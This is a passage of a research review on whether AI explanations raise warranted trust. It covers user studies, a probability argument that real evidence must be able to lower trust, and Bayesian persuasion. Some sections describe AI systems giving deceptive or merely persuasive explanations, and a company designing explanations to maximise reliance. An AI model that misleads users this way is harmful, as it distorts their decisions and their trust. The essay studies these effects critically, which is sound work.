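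After excluding careless and inconsistent responses, Winikoff had 104 participants. They read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Median trust in the robot was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone the figures were 3.67 and 3.17, and both differences were statistically significant. Participants without explanations were in between, at 3.33 and 3.5, and did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. (In one place Winikoff gives the two medians for full explanations the other way round, but they are below the medians for no explanation either way.)

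The experiment shows that participants trusted the system more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. It does not show that contrastive explanations raised trust or that full ones lowered it, although Winikoff writes in the discussion that full explanations "reduced trust". Compared with no explanation, full explanations lowered participants' belief that the system had done the right thing, but only in two of the six scenarios.

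Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex, but the other results do little to support this. Participants who read full explanations were not significantly more likely to think the level of detail was wrong than those who read contrastive ones. When all participants saw both kinds of explanation at the end, they preferred the full ones in the two scenarios where full explanations had lowered belief in the system.

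Too much detail in an explanation can also do harm without affecting trust. In one of the few studies that Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations. More detail made the explanations harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate, but it had no significant effect on trust.

### Nothing new, or nothing useful

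Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, studied symptom checkers, apps that suggest what might be causing a person's symptoms. They showed 750 healthy people a three-minute video of a chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head. The chatbot gave no explanation, named the symptoms that counted most toward the diagnosis, reported that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received the same diagnosis, or gave a counterfactual, such as "If your scalp and jaw didn't hurt, I'd have suggested you had a Migraine."

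For migraine, trust did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.65, above the usual threshold of 0.05). Woodcock and colleagues think this is because participants already knew about migraine, which affects about one person in seven. Many had probably guessed the diagnosis before the chatbot gave it. For temporal arteritis, p was 0.09, which Woodcock and colleagues call marginally significant, though it is also above that threshold.

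Prior knowledge could reasonably account for the result, but this is untested because the researchers did not measure what participants knew and used how common each disease is as a substitute. There are other possible reasons. Everyone watched the chatbot ask about symptoms and then read a description of the disease, so even the group without an explanation had a good idea of where the diagnosis came from. The groups for each disease had only about 90 people each, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

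Winikoff cites an earlier experiment in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. Kaptein and colleagues similarly speculated that telling people things they already knew had put them off.

An explanation may also fail to address what worries the user. Of the 195 participants who commented on the symptom checker, 59 worried that it might have missed something more serious. Someone who fears a stroke learns little from hearing why the diagnosis was temporal arteritis and not migraine. They might understand the explanation and still be unable to use it to judge the diagnosis.

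The same problem may explain why explanations did not increase reported trust in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues, 2021). The researchers asked 1,473 Americans how likely they would be to share 20 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw warning labels on the false headlines, and others saw the labels with an explanation of the system that produced them, which combined AI with the judgments of ordinary people. There was some evidence that participants found the labels more informative with the explanation. But the explanation was general and the same for every label, so it could not help people tell whether a particular label was right. The researchers did not test whether this was why trust did not increase.

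### How often clinicians' trust fails to rise

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, reviewed ten studies of clinicians published up to March 2023. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect (though the reviewers' discussion treats one of these as inconclusive), and two found that explanations could increase or decrease it. Ud Din and colleagues found more favourable results in a more recent review, which covers only medical imaging. Of 33 studies that measured trust explicitly, 24 reported a rise, seven mixed effects, one no change and one a fall.

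Both counts fit a small positive average effect, and both rule out the idea that explanations always increase trust. But some of the positive results are weak evidence that explanations caused an increase. In one of the five that Rosenbacke and colleagues counted, 70% of pathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, but nobody measured the change. Another found that physicians trusted AI more if they thought its results were more explainable, which is only a correlation. A third did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. By contrast, one of the null results came from an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which 223 physicians looked at X-rays with and without annotations.

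The review also includes the most direct evidence about why explanations fail, a study in which Naiseh and colleagues observed and interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists who were using a system for cancer prescriptions. The clinicians skipped many explanations, so those explanations could not affect their trust. They skipped them because they were not interested, did not want the delay, or found the explanations redundant, too complex or irrelevant to the case. This supports three of the five reasons, since redundant explanations tell people nothing new, complex ones are hard to understand, and long ones take too much time. It explains why trust might stay the same, but not why it would fall.

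### Were these just bad explanations?

Someone who believes that explanations raise trust can reply that these experiments used bad explanations. Four coloured words explain little about how a neural network works, and a list of six beliefs and preferences is a poor answer to a simple question. On this view, the failures show only that researchers need to write better explanations.

The reply is true by definition, and so uninformative, if a good explanation means one that raises trust. Woodcock and colleagues come close to defining it that way. They used trust to measure the quality of their explanations, on the grounds that "good explanations are known to increase trust in AI systems". When the explanations made little difference, they inferred that the explanations had not been complete enough. Unlike the trust scores, the comments about missed diseases are independent evidence for that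 conclusion.

The reply is more substantive if "good" means something researchers can check without asking about trust, but then some of the explanations that failed to raise trust count as good. If "good" means faithful, the influential words shown in the tweet experiment qualify, and they lowered trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time. If it means informative, the explanations of the fake-news labels arguably qualify, but they did not raise trust even though the labels were always correct. If it means preferred by people, full explanations qualify in the two scenarios where they made participants less confident that the agent had acted correctly.

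The quality of an explanation does matter. Faithful words produced more trust than random ones for the 76% classifier, and contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for the software agents. But neither the faithful words nor the contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation. An experiment that compares only good explanations with bad ones could easily miss this, and its results would seem to support the hypothesis that explanations produce trust.

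Explanations may still produce trust when they are faithful, clear, brief, relevant and new to the reader, since none of the failures clearly involves an explanation that meets all of these standards. But this narrower claim is much less useful to an engineer who wants to specify explainability and expect trust to follow, because whether an explanation is new or relevant depends on the reader. A contrastive explanation, for example, works only if it addresses the alternative the reader has in mind. Winikoff recommends letting users name that alternative themselves, and Woodcock and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about patients.

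Even an explanation that suits its reader perfectly should lower trust if the system is bad, so the claim that explanations produce trust also has to be limited to systems that work well. The melanoma study came fairly close to meeting these conditions, but average trust rose only slightly.

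## Why a reason to trust must also be able to lower trust

Better explanations might have prevented some of these failures. But if an explanation could never lower trust, it would not give anyone a reason to trust a system either. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, as Jacovi and colleagues define the term. An explanation can therefore contribute to warranted trust only if the explanations people see depend on whether the system is trustworthy.
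2. A particular explanation is a reason to trust the system only if a trustworthy system is more likely to produce it than an untrustworthy one. If both are equally likely to produce it, seeing it tells you nothing about which kind of system you have.
3. For each kind of system, the probabilities of all the possible explanations (including a garbled one or none at all) add up to 1. So if a trustworthy system is more likely to produce one explanation, an untrustworthy system must be more likely to produce at least one of the others.
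4. Anyone who sees one of those others has a reason to trust the system less.

So if every possible explanation would raise trust, none of them is evidence that the system is trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues do not make this argument, which combines their definition of warranted trust with elementary probability. It treats a person's trust as the probability they assign to the system being trustworthy.

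Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell Me You Love Me*, argues that no correct theory of justified belief allows a "no-lose investigation", which might support a conclusion but could not count against it. In one of his examples, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his love affairs, truthfully if he has had many and otherwise by inventing convincing ones. The king will hear the same sort of stories either way, so they give him no reason to believe the rumour, even if they are all true. The explanations that Sadeghi and colleagues gave their participants were like the jester's stories, because the researchers had designed them to justify whatever the system guessed.

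### A worked example

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a new diagnostic system is trustworthy. She looks at one explanation and judges whether it seems sensible. The probability that it will is 0.9 if the system is trustworthy and 0.5 if it is not. These numbers are invented, but they make the argument easier to follow. Out of 100 such systems, she should expect:

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Total |
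|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation seems sensible | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| Explanation seems odd | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Her probability that the system is trustworthy should rise from 0.6 to 54/74, or about 0.73, if the explanation seems sensible, and fall to 6/26, or about 0.23, if it seems odd. The fall is nearly three times as large as the rise but only about a third as likely, so the probability-weighted average is still 0.6.

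The average has to stay the same whatever numbers we choose. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on a forum about reasoning, states the rule and gives its textbook names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. If T means that the system is trustworthy and S that its explanation seems sensible, then:

P(T) = P(T given S) × P(S) + P(T given not S) × P(not S)

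The left side is the doctor's belief before she sees the explanation, and the right side is the average of what she might believe afterwards. If she expected the explanation to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already.

The better explanations distinguish trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones, the further they can move her belief in either direction. If untrustworthy systems produced sensible explanations with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, a sensible explanation would raise her belief to 0.93, and an odd one would lower it to 0.14. If the probability were 0.9 for both kinds of system, neither kind of explanation would change her belief.

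These probabilities also depend on the reader. Jacovi and colleagues note that a layperson might easily follow a small decision tree, which reaches its output through a few yes-or-no questions, without knowing which questions an expert would ask. A sensible tree and an odd one would look much the same to this reader, so neither should change their trust.

### Testing whether trust is warranted

In the example, the doctor's belief would average 0.68 over the trustworthy systems and 0.48 over the untrustworthy ones. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test that would measure this difference by comparing trust before and after a change to the system. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust is warranted. If sensible explanations were equally likely from both kinds of system, they would produce no such change, however much the doctor trusted the system.

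The tweet experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues comes close to this test, although different people rated each classifier. Without explanations, average trust was 1.0 points higher for the best classifier than for the worst. The gap was 0.8 with faithful explanations and 0.7 with random ones. So trust responded to the classifier's quality, but explanations did not make it more responsive. The test needs a group without explanations because participants could see that the worst classifier's answers were wrong. Without that group, researchers might credit the explanations with a difference in trust that the answers caused.

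Trust can pass the test and still be too high or too low. Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that a causal link between trustworthiness and trust does not justify any particular level of trust. If a doctor's confidence in a system drops from 0.99 to 0.9 when someone ruins it, her trust has responded to its trustworthiness but is still far too high.

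### More reliance without more belief

Explanations can greatly increase reliance even if average belief stays the same. Suppose the doctor uses a system only if she thinks it is at least 70% likely to be trustworthy. Without explanations, she thinks each system is 60% likely to be trustworthy, so she never uses one. With explanations, she uses the 74 systems out of 100 whose explanations seem sensible, of which 20 (27%) are untrustworthy.

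This is an instance of a result in economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether one person can benefit from choosing what information another gets, even if the other is perfectly rational and knows why it was chosen. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without an investigation she acquits everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%.

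The prosecutor can win more convictions with a less accurate investigation. He chooses one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones, and the law requires him to report the result honestly. The investigation then incriminates 60% of defendants, half of them innocent. The judge knows this, but she convicts them all because each is as likely to be guilty as innocent. She makes the right decision 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

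The same method shows how a company could maximise the doctor's use of its systems. It would design explanations that seem sensible for every trustworthy system and for about 64% of the untrustworthy ones, the largest share at which a sensible explanation still raises her belief that a system is trustworthy to 0.7. To see whether this helps her, suppose she gains 3 points by using a trustworthy system and loses 7 by using an untrustworthy one. Using a system then becomes worthwhile at a belief of exactly 0.7.

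| Explanations, for 100 systems | Systems she uses | Untrustworthy ones among them | Her total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| As in the worked example | 74 | 20 | 22 |
| Designed to maximise use | 86 | 26 | 0 |
| Always reveal whether a system is trustworthy | 60 | 0 | 180 |

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes measuring an explanation's value by how much it could improve a perfectly rational person's decisions. In the worked example, the explanations that produce the most reliance are worth nothing to the doctor by this measure, and the most valuable ones produce less reliance.

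The company gains only because the doctor was not already using its systems. If her belief had started at 0.8, she would have used all 100 without any explanations. The explanations in the worked example would then lower her belief to 0.44 in 18 cases, and she would stop using those systems. So the same explanations can raise reliance among sceptical people and lower it among people who were already willing to rely on the system, even if everyone reasons perfectly. The gain also depends on the decision being all or nothing. If the doctor's reliance rose in proportion to her belief, her average reliance could not change either. All-or-nothing decisions are therefore another reason an experiment might find a change in behaviour but not in trust ratings.

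*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that conversations with chatbots are especially open to this kind of persuasion, and that designers have an overriding incentive to maximise usage rather than benefit to users. But Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot distort or hide the result once it is known, and that the receiver knows how the sender chose the investigation. A chatbot's users rarely know how often a bad answer would come with an equally good explanation. They could therefore be made worse off by the persuasion, whereas the judge is not.

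### What if people do not reason this way?

The most obvious objection is that real people do not update their beliefs according to the rules of probability. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, model one way they might fail to. An algorithm picks out a few facts about a case, such as the key points of a job application, for the person deciding it. A sophisticated reader considers why the algorithm chose those facts, while a naive reader takes them at face value. Guo and Spiess prove that the best way to choose facts for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones.

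In the doctor's case, suppose the software shows only explanations that seem sensible. A sophisticated doctor treats a missing explanation as a bad sign and lowers her belief to 0.23. A naive doctor ignores the absence and stays at 0.6, so her belief averages about 0.7 over the 100 systems, although none of them has improved. Guo and Spiess assume that the designer wants the same thing as the reader, but note that a designer with other aims could mislead people by leaving out the most relevant facts.

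People can also respond to things that are not evidence. *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* (Salow 2018) argues that you cannot deliberately collect evidence in a way you expect to favour one conclusion. A juror who knows that the prosecutor will mention only incriminating facts should discount a case that is no stronger than she expected. But Salow accepts that you could influence your own beliefs by printing the arguments for one side in a clean, bold font and those for the other in Comic Sans. An explanation that sustains trust through its style alone also influences beliefs without changing the evidence.

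The argument is about when people's reactions to explanations are justified, not how people will react. If explanations raise trust in bad systems as much as in good ones, the increase is not a response to trustworthiness.

A rise in average trust can be justified, however. The doctor's average belief stays at 0.6 only if she is right that 60% of systems are trustworthy. If 80% were, her average belief would rise to 0.64 even if she reasoned perfectly, because she had started out too pessimistic.

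### A guarantee for trustworthy systems only

A defender of explanations could accept all this and claim only that explanations raise trust in trustworthy systems. This is true on average for people who reason correctly. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that if a hypothesis is true, the average belief in it after seeing evidence is never lower than before, and is higher unless the evidence is uninformative. This is why the doctor's belief averages 0.68 over the trustworthy systems.

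But a rise in average trust does not guarantee a rise for a particular system. In an example from the same paper, Alice thinks a die has a 0.1 probability of being loaded to land on five slightly more often than it should. If the die is loaded, a single throw still has an 80% chance of showing another number, which would lower her belief to about 0.096. Her average belief rises, but only to 0.10064. Similarly, six of the doctor's 60 trustworthy systems give odd explanations, and she comes to trust them much less. The faithful explanations that lowered trust in the best tweet classifier may be another example.

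Francetich and Kreps also give an upper limit on how often evidence can badly mislead people. If a system is trustworthy and a user initially gives that a probability of 0.6, the chance that their belief is below 0.1 at any given time is at most ln(0.6)/ln(0.1), or about 22%. This limit applies however many explanations the user has seen, provided they know how likely each kind of system is to give each explanation, which few users do.

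Explanations can be guaranteed to raise trust in every trustworthy system if such systems never give explanations that seem odd. An odd explanation would then prove that a system was untrustworthy, and trust in it should fall to zero. So even this guarantee depends on explanations being able to lower trust. It is also of little use to someone deciding whether to trust a system, because they can't know that it applies unless they already know the system is trustworthy.

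### Safer use without more trust

An explanation can also be useful because it exposes a system's errors, even if it doesn't make anyone think better of the system. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly only half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation shows which kinds of cases the model tends to get right, people can trust the model on those cases. Jacovi and colleagues count this as making the model more trustworthy. Ferrario and Loi disagree, because the model is as accurate as before and only a person's use of it has improved.

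Ferrario and Loi seem right about this, and the rule about averages explains why. Suppose the model is right about 90% of loan applicants from one group and 10% from another group of the same size. A loan officer who learns this goes from 50% confidence in every answer to 90% for the first group and 10% for the second, so her average confidence is still 50%. She makes better decisions because her confidence now differs from case to case.

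Ferrario and Loi give the example of a dermatologist who disagrees with a system that is usually more accurate than doctors with his experience. He is reluctant to overrule it until an explanation shows that its answer depended mostly on parts of the image far from the lesion. He then follows his own judgment. The explanation rightly lowers his trust in that answer. But if explanations make him better at catching the system's errors, his patient has more reason to trust the doctor and system together.

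## Trust gained from the presence or style of an explanation

People may trust a system more merely because it gave an explanation, or because the explanation was long, fluent or confident. This trust is usually unwarranted because it does not depend on what the explanation reveals about the system.

### The copying-machine experiment

Discussions of this worry usually start with an experiment that did not involve AI. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) studied 120 people who were about to use a library copying machine. An experimenter asked to go first and gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The paper called the empty reason "placebic", a word some AI researchers now use for empty explanations. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than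 the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people who heard a small request followed a script of agreeing to any favour that came with a reason, without taking in what the reason was. A large request took enough effort to make people pay attention, and an empty reason then worked no better than giving no reason.

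The groups were small, and the jump from 60% to 93% is the difference between 9 and 14 people out of 15. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that this difference of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14, which puts it only a little more than two standard errors from zero. He does not think that is enough to rely on when the data allow so many possible comparisons. The evidence that the effect depends on the size of the favour is weaker still (33 points, with a standard error of 19). If we ignore the size of the favour, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one, so the empty reason raised agreement only half as much as the real one.

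*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) repeated parts of the experiment and got a different result. Fewer people gave way to an experimenter who said "because I don't want to wait" than to one who said "because I feel really sick". If any reason would do, both should have worked equally well. Neither reason is empty, though, so this was not an exact replication. In a reply that Gelman quotes, Langer and colleagues maintained that "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not." That is hard to dispute, but much weaker than the popular lesson that a meaningless reason works as well as a good one.

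Even if the result is sound, it may not apply to explanations from machines. The people at the copier were deciding whether to do a stranger a favour, and an empty reason may have helped only by making the request sound more polite.

### Empty explanations from software

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried the same idea with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty participants used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and how certain a recommendation was.

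On most of the statements about trust, the median rating was 3 out of 5 without explanations and 4 with either empty or real ones. Eight of the ten people who saw empty explanations agreed that these had made the algorithm more understandable. Eiband and colleagues conclude that empty explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. But on the most direct statement, "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", the median rose from 3 without explanations to 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. Three people strongly agreed with it after empty explanations, and six after real ones. The content of the explanations may well have affected trust, but groups of ten are too small to tell.

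The app also recommended a salad for lunch. The mother disliked salad and wanted something else if that would not affect her diet too much. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between two groups of ten about 9% of the time. The explanation meant to be empty also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, which is relevant to deciding whether to overrule the mother's taste. All four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for her, so they may have been responding to that promise rather than to the mere presence of an explanation.

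*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 189 participants learned to choose the best age for people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. One group saw only that. A second group also read an empty explanation, for instance that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. A third group instead read an "actionable" explanation, which gave a reason they could apply to other cases, for instance that this person will live a long time and so should file later to get higher monthly payments.

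All participants then worked through ten new cases without help, with a bonus for accuracy. Their choices were off by an average of 2.5 years after actionable explanations, 2.9 after none and 3.1 after empty ones. Participants who had read actionable explanations did significantly better than those who had read empty ones, who did no better than those who had read none. Yet the two groups that had read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

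So people's satisfaction did not reflect how much the explanations had taught them. This does not show that empty explanations earn trust, because people can enjoy using an agent without being willing to depend on it. It also does not show that empty explanations satisfy people more than no explanation, because the group without explanations had no agent to rate. All three groups rated how well the practice had prepared them. Shymanski and colleagues had predicted higher ratings from the group given empty explanations than from the group given none, but its ratings were not significantly higher.

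Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Otherwise, researchers may attribute an effect to an explanation's content when any explanation would have had the same effect. The melanoma, egg-cooking and house-price experiments had no group with empty explanations, so some of the small increases they found could have come from simply having an explanation. In the fact-checking experiment, the comparison group read something close to an empty explanation, a text that only restated the verdict and the certainty. Their trust was about the same as that of participants who read real explanations.

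### More trust, less reliance

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) studied "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but have no connection to how the system works. Eighty people heard clips of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries and guessed whether each had finished first or last. They then saw a supposed AI's predictions, half of which were right, and could change their answers. Half the participants also read a bogus explanation of each prediction.

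People who read the explanations said they trusted the AI more but followed it less, though neither difference was statistically significant. Their median trust was −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for people who saw only the predictions. Of the 40 people with explanations, 7 ever switched to the AI's answer, compared with 10 of the 40 without.

The two measures also came largely from different people. Only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire. In the group without explanations, ten people had switched to the AI's prediction at least once, but only one of them rated their trust in it. Ratings from the other nine might have closed the gap. The group with explanations also did better before seeing any predictions (70% right, compared with 63%), so its members had less reason to switch. A larger experiment would therefore be needed to establish the mismatch.

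The mismatch, if real, need not be a contradiction, because an explanation can raise someone's trust rating of an AI without persuading them to switch. To switch, they must trust the system's judgment of a song more than their own. The ratings were also mixed. When Spillner and colleagues asked whether the AI could pick the next Eurovision winner, more of the people who had read explanations answered "very unlikely".

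Most people who commented on the explanations found them plausible. Participants knew that the AI had only the artist, country and lyrics, but nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery.

### Fluent explanations from language models

The diet app's explanations look uninformative on a second reading. Flaws in a language model's explanations are harder to notice, because the model can write a fluent, detailed explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

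*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) examined the effect of explanation length. In one experiment, 179 people saw questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 60 to 115 words), some with a short one (about 25 to 35 words), and some with only a statement of how sure the model was. Explanation length varied independently of whether the answer was right.

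People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no reasons. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a typical participant rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, where 0.5 is guessing. Long explanations contain more reasons as well as more words, so either could have raised people's confidence. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old, but newer ones are at least as fluent.

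People were also much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". In the experiment, the wording had no connection to how likely the answer was to be right. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the probability the model assigned to its answer. In those cases, people estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the style of an explanation can be useful evidence, but only if it is connected to the system's reliability.

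*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) separates the effect of an explanation's presence from the effect of its plausibility. In the experiment, 300 people rated how sure they were that each of ten health claims was true, before and after seeing the verdict of a simulated AI fact-checker. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdict. Others also saw an explanation, either a plausible one written by ChatGPT or an implausible one that was vague, irrelevant or supported the opposite verdict.

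Averaged over the ten claims, 58% of people moved towards the verdict when they saw it alone, 60% when it came with an implausible explanation and 69% when it came with a plausible one. The presence of an explanation therefore added almost nothing to the large effect of the verdict, but a plausible explanation added about 11 percentage points. For three claims, most people had the right view before they saw a wrong verdict. On all three, most were still right after seeing the verdict alone, but most were wrong after seeing it with a plausible explanation.

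Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, similarly found that an AI system's false claims about news headlines were more convincing when it explained them. About half of the 1,192 participants rated headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and the rest rated trivia. When the system called a false headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. When the system called a true headline false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

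The result in the title, that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones, is less impressive than it sounds. If people already leaned towards the truth, honest explanations had less room to change their beliefs. Danry and colleagues suggest instead that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news often is.

Both experiments measured belief in a claim rather than trust in the system, and people can distrust a system but still think it has made a good point. Sergeeva and colleagues found only a weak connection between people's trust in the fact-checker and how far they changed their minds, and an even weaker one when the explanations were plausible. They suggest that people judge a plausible explanation on its merits, but rely on the system's reputation when they have nothing better. If so, a persuasive explanation can make people accept an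 output without making them trust the system more.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) report in *When AI Persuades* that more than 200 participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations nearly as much as they trusted right answers with ordinary explanations.

### Agreeing with the verdict

People may also trust a system because they agree with its conclusion, and pay little attention to how it got there. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with moral judgments. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short text, a model's verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed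 with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Agreement correlated very strongly with trust (0.82), and Park and colleagues call it the dominant influence on trust even when the reasoning is flawed. But flaws did lower trust, by as much as a full point, depending on whether people noticed them. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who did not gave 3.12, almost as high as the rating for sound reasoning.

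The missing steps are the most worrying, because most people overlooked them. The 39.4% figure probably overstates how many noticed, since 15.5% of people reported an error when there was none. Participants also had to say whether there was an error, which chatbots do not normally ask users to do.

A correlation between two ratings that people gave one after the other cannot show that agreement caused trust. The reasoning may have persuaded some people both to agree with the verdict and to trust the system. Asking people whether they would trust the system with similar moral judgments is also not very different from asking whether they agree with it. In the melanoma study, where there were right answers, clinicians also trusted the system's diagnoses far more when they agreed with them.

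It can be reasonable to trust a system more because you agree with it. Suppose a doctor and a system each give the right answer to 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are right is 64/68, or about 94%. But this calculation applies only if the doctor reached her answer on her own. If she agrees because of the system's explanation, her agreement is not independent evidence that the system is right.

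Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. When it used confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious", 41% of people reported an error, compared with 47% when the tone was neutral. Average trust was 2.70 in both cases. Expressions of certainty had a much stronger effect in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, perhaps because most participants knew too little about the questions to judge the answers in any other way. In Park's study, almost everyone could compare the verdict with their own moral opinions.

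### Habit or inference?

An explanation might raise trust, whatever its content, because people habitually treat any explanation as a sign of competence, much as people at the copier supposedly accepted any reason. Or people may be sensibly inferring that the system is probably better because it can explain itself, since systems that can are often better than systems that cannot. Jacovi and colleagues described a similar inference, from a good interface to a good model.

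The ability to write good explanations might be evidence that a language model is generally capable. But if the model explains all its answers equally well, a good explanation is not evidence that a particular answer is right.

To test whether the extra trust comes from inference or habit, researchers could show everyone the same explanations but tell some people that good and bad systems alike produce them. Among those people, the extra trust should disappear if it comes from inference and remain if it comes from habit. Researchers could also let people see, over many cases, how often the system is right. A sensible person would gradually stop treating explanations as a clue to competence and use the system's record instead. None of the experiments above included either test.

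Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had made the decision, but not when they thought a machine had. If people responded automatically to anything that sounded like a reason, it should not have mattered who made the decision. They may have inferred that a person who takes the trouble to give a reason is more conscientious, but not have inferred this about a program, since any program can display a sentence with "because" in it. The result is also evidence against the idea that empty explanations increase trust in software, as they seemed to in the diet app.

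Explanations also fail to build trust when they are visibly poor. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which people significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Highlighting random words lowered trust in two of the three tweet classifiers. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations did less to make people believe false headlines when the explanations did not logically support the verdict, but they found no significant difference for true headlines.

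People therefore seem to read explanations closely enough to reject the ones that make no sense, so not just any explanation will produce trust. They may still trust explanations that seem sensible on a quick reading, as most of what a language model writes does. How quickly people read probably depends on what is at stake. Eiband and colleagues deliberately chose a low-risk app to match the small favours asked at the copier, and left to later research whether empty explanations also produce trust for high-risk decisions, such as medical ones.

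## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

An explanation can make people accept more of a system's answers without making them better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. Experiments often fail to separate these two effects, because either can increase the number of correct decisions.

Suppose people accept 60% of a system's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and explanations raise both figures to 75%. People still can't tell right answers from wrong ones. But if a correct judgment means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, they will make more correct judgments when the system is right more than half the time, and fewer when it is right less than half the time.

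| How often the system is right | Correct judgments at 60% acceptance | Correct judgments at 75% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 46% | 40% |

More generally, if a share p of answers are right, and explanations raise acceptance of right answers by R percentage points and of wrong ones by W, the share of correct judgments changes by pR − (1 − p)W. In the first row, the change is 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 15, or 12 percentage points.

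In an experiment with a very accurate system, explanations can therefore improve people's decisions just by making them more compliant. If the system is right 90% of the time, people would do even better by accepting every answer. If it is right exactly half the time, greater compliance alone does not change how many decisions are correct, so any improvement must come from telling right answers from wrong ones.

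### When people are as accurate as the system

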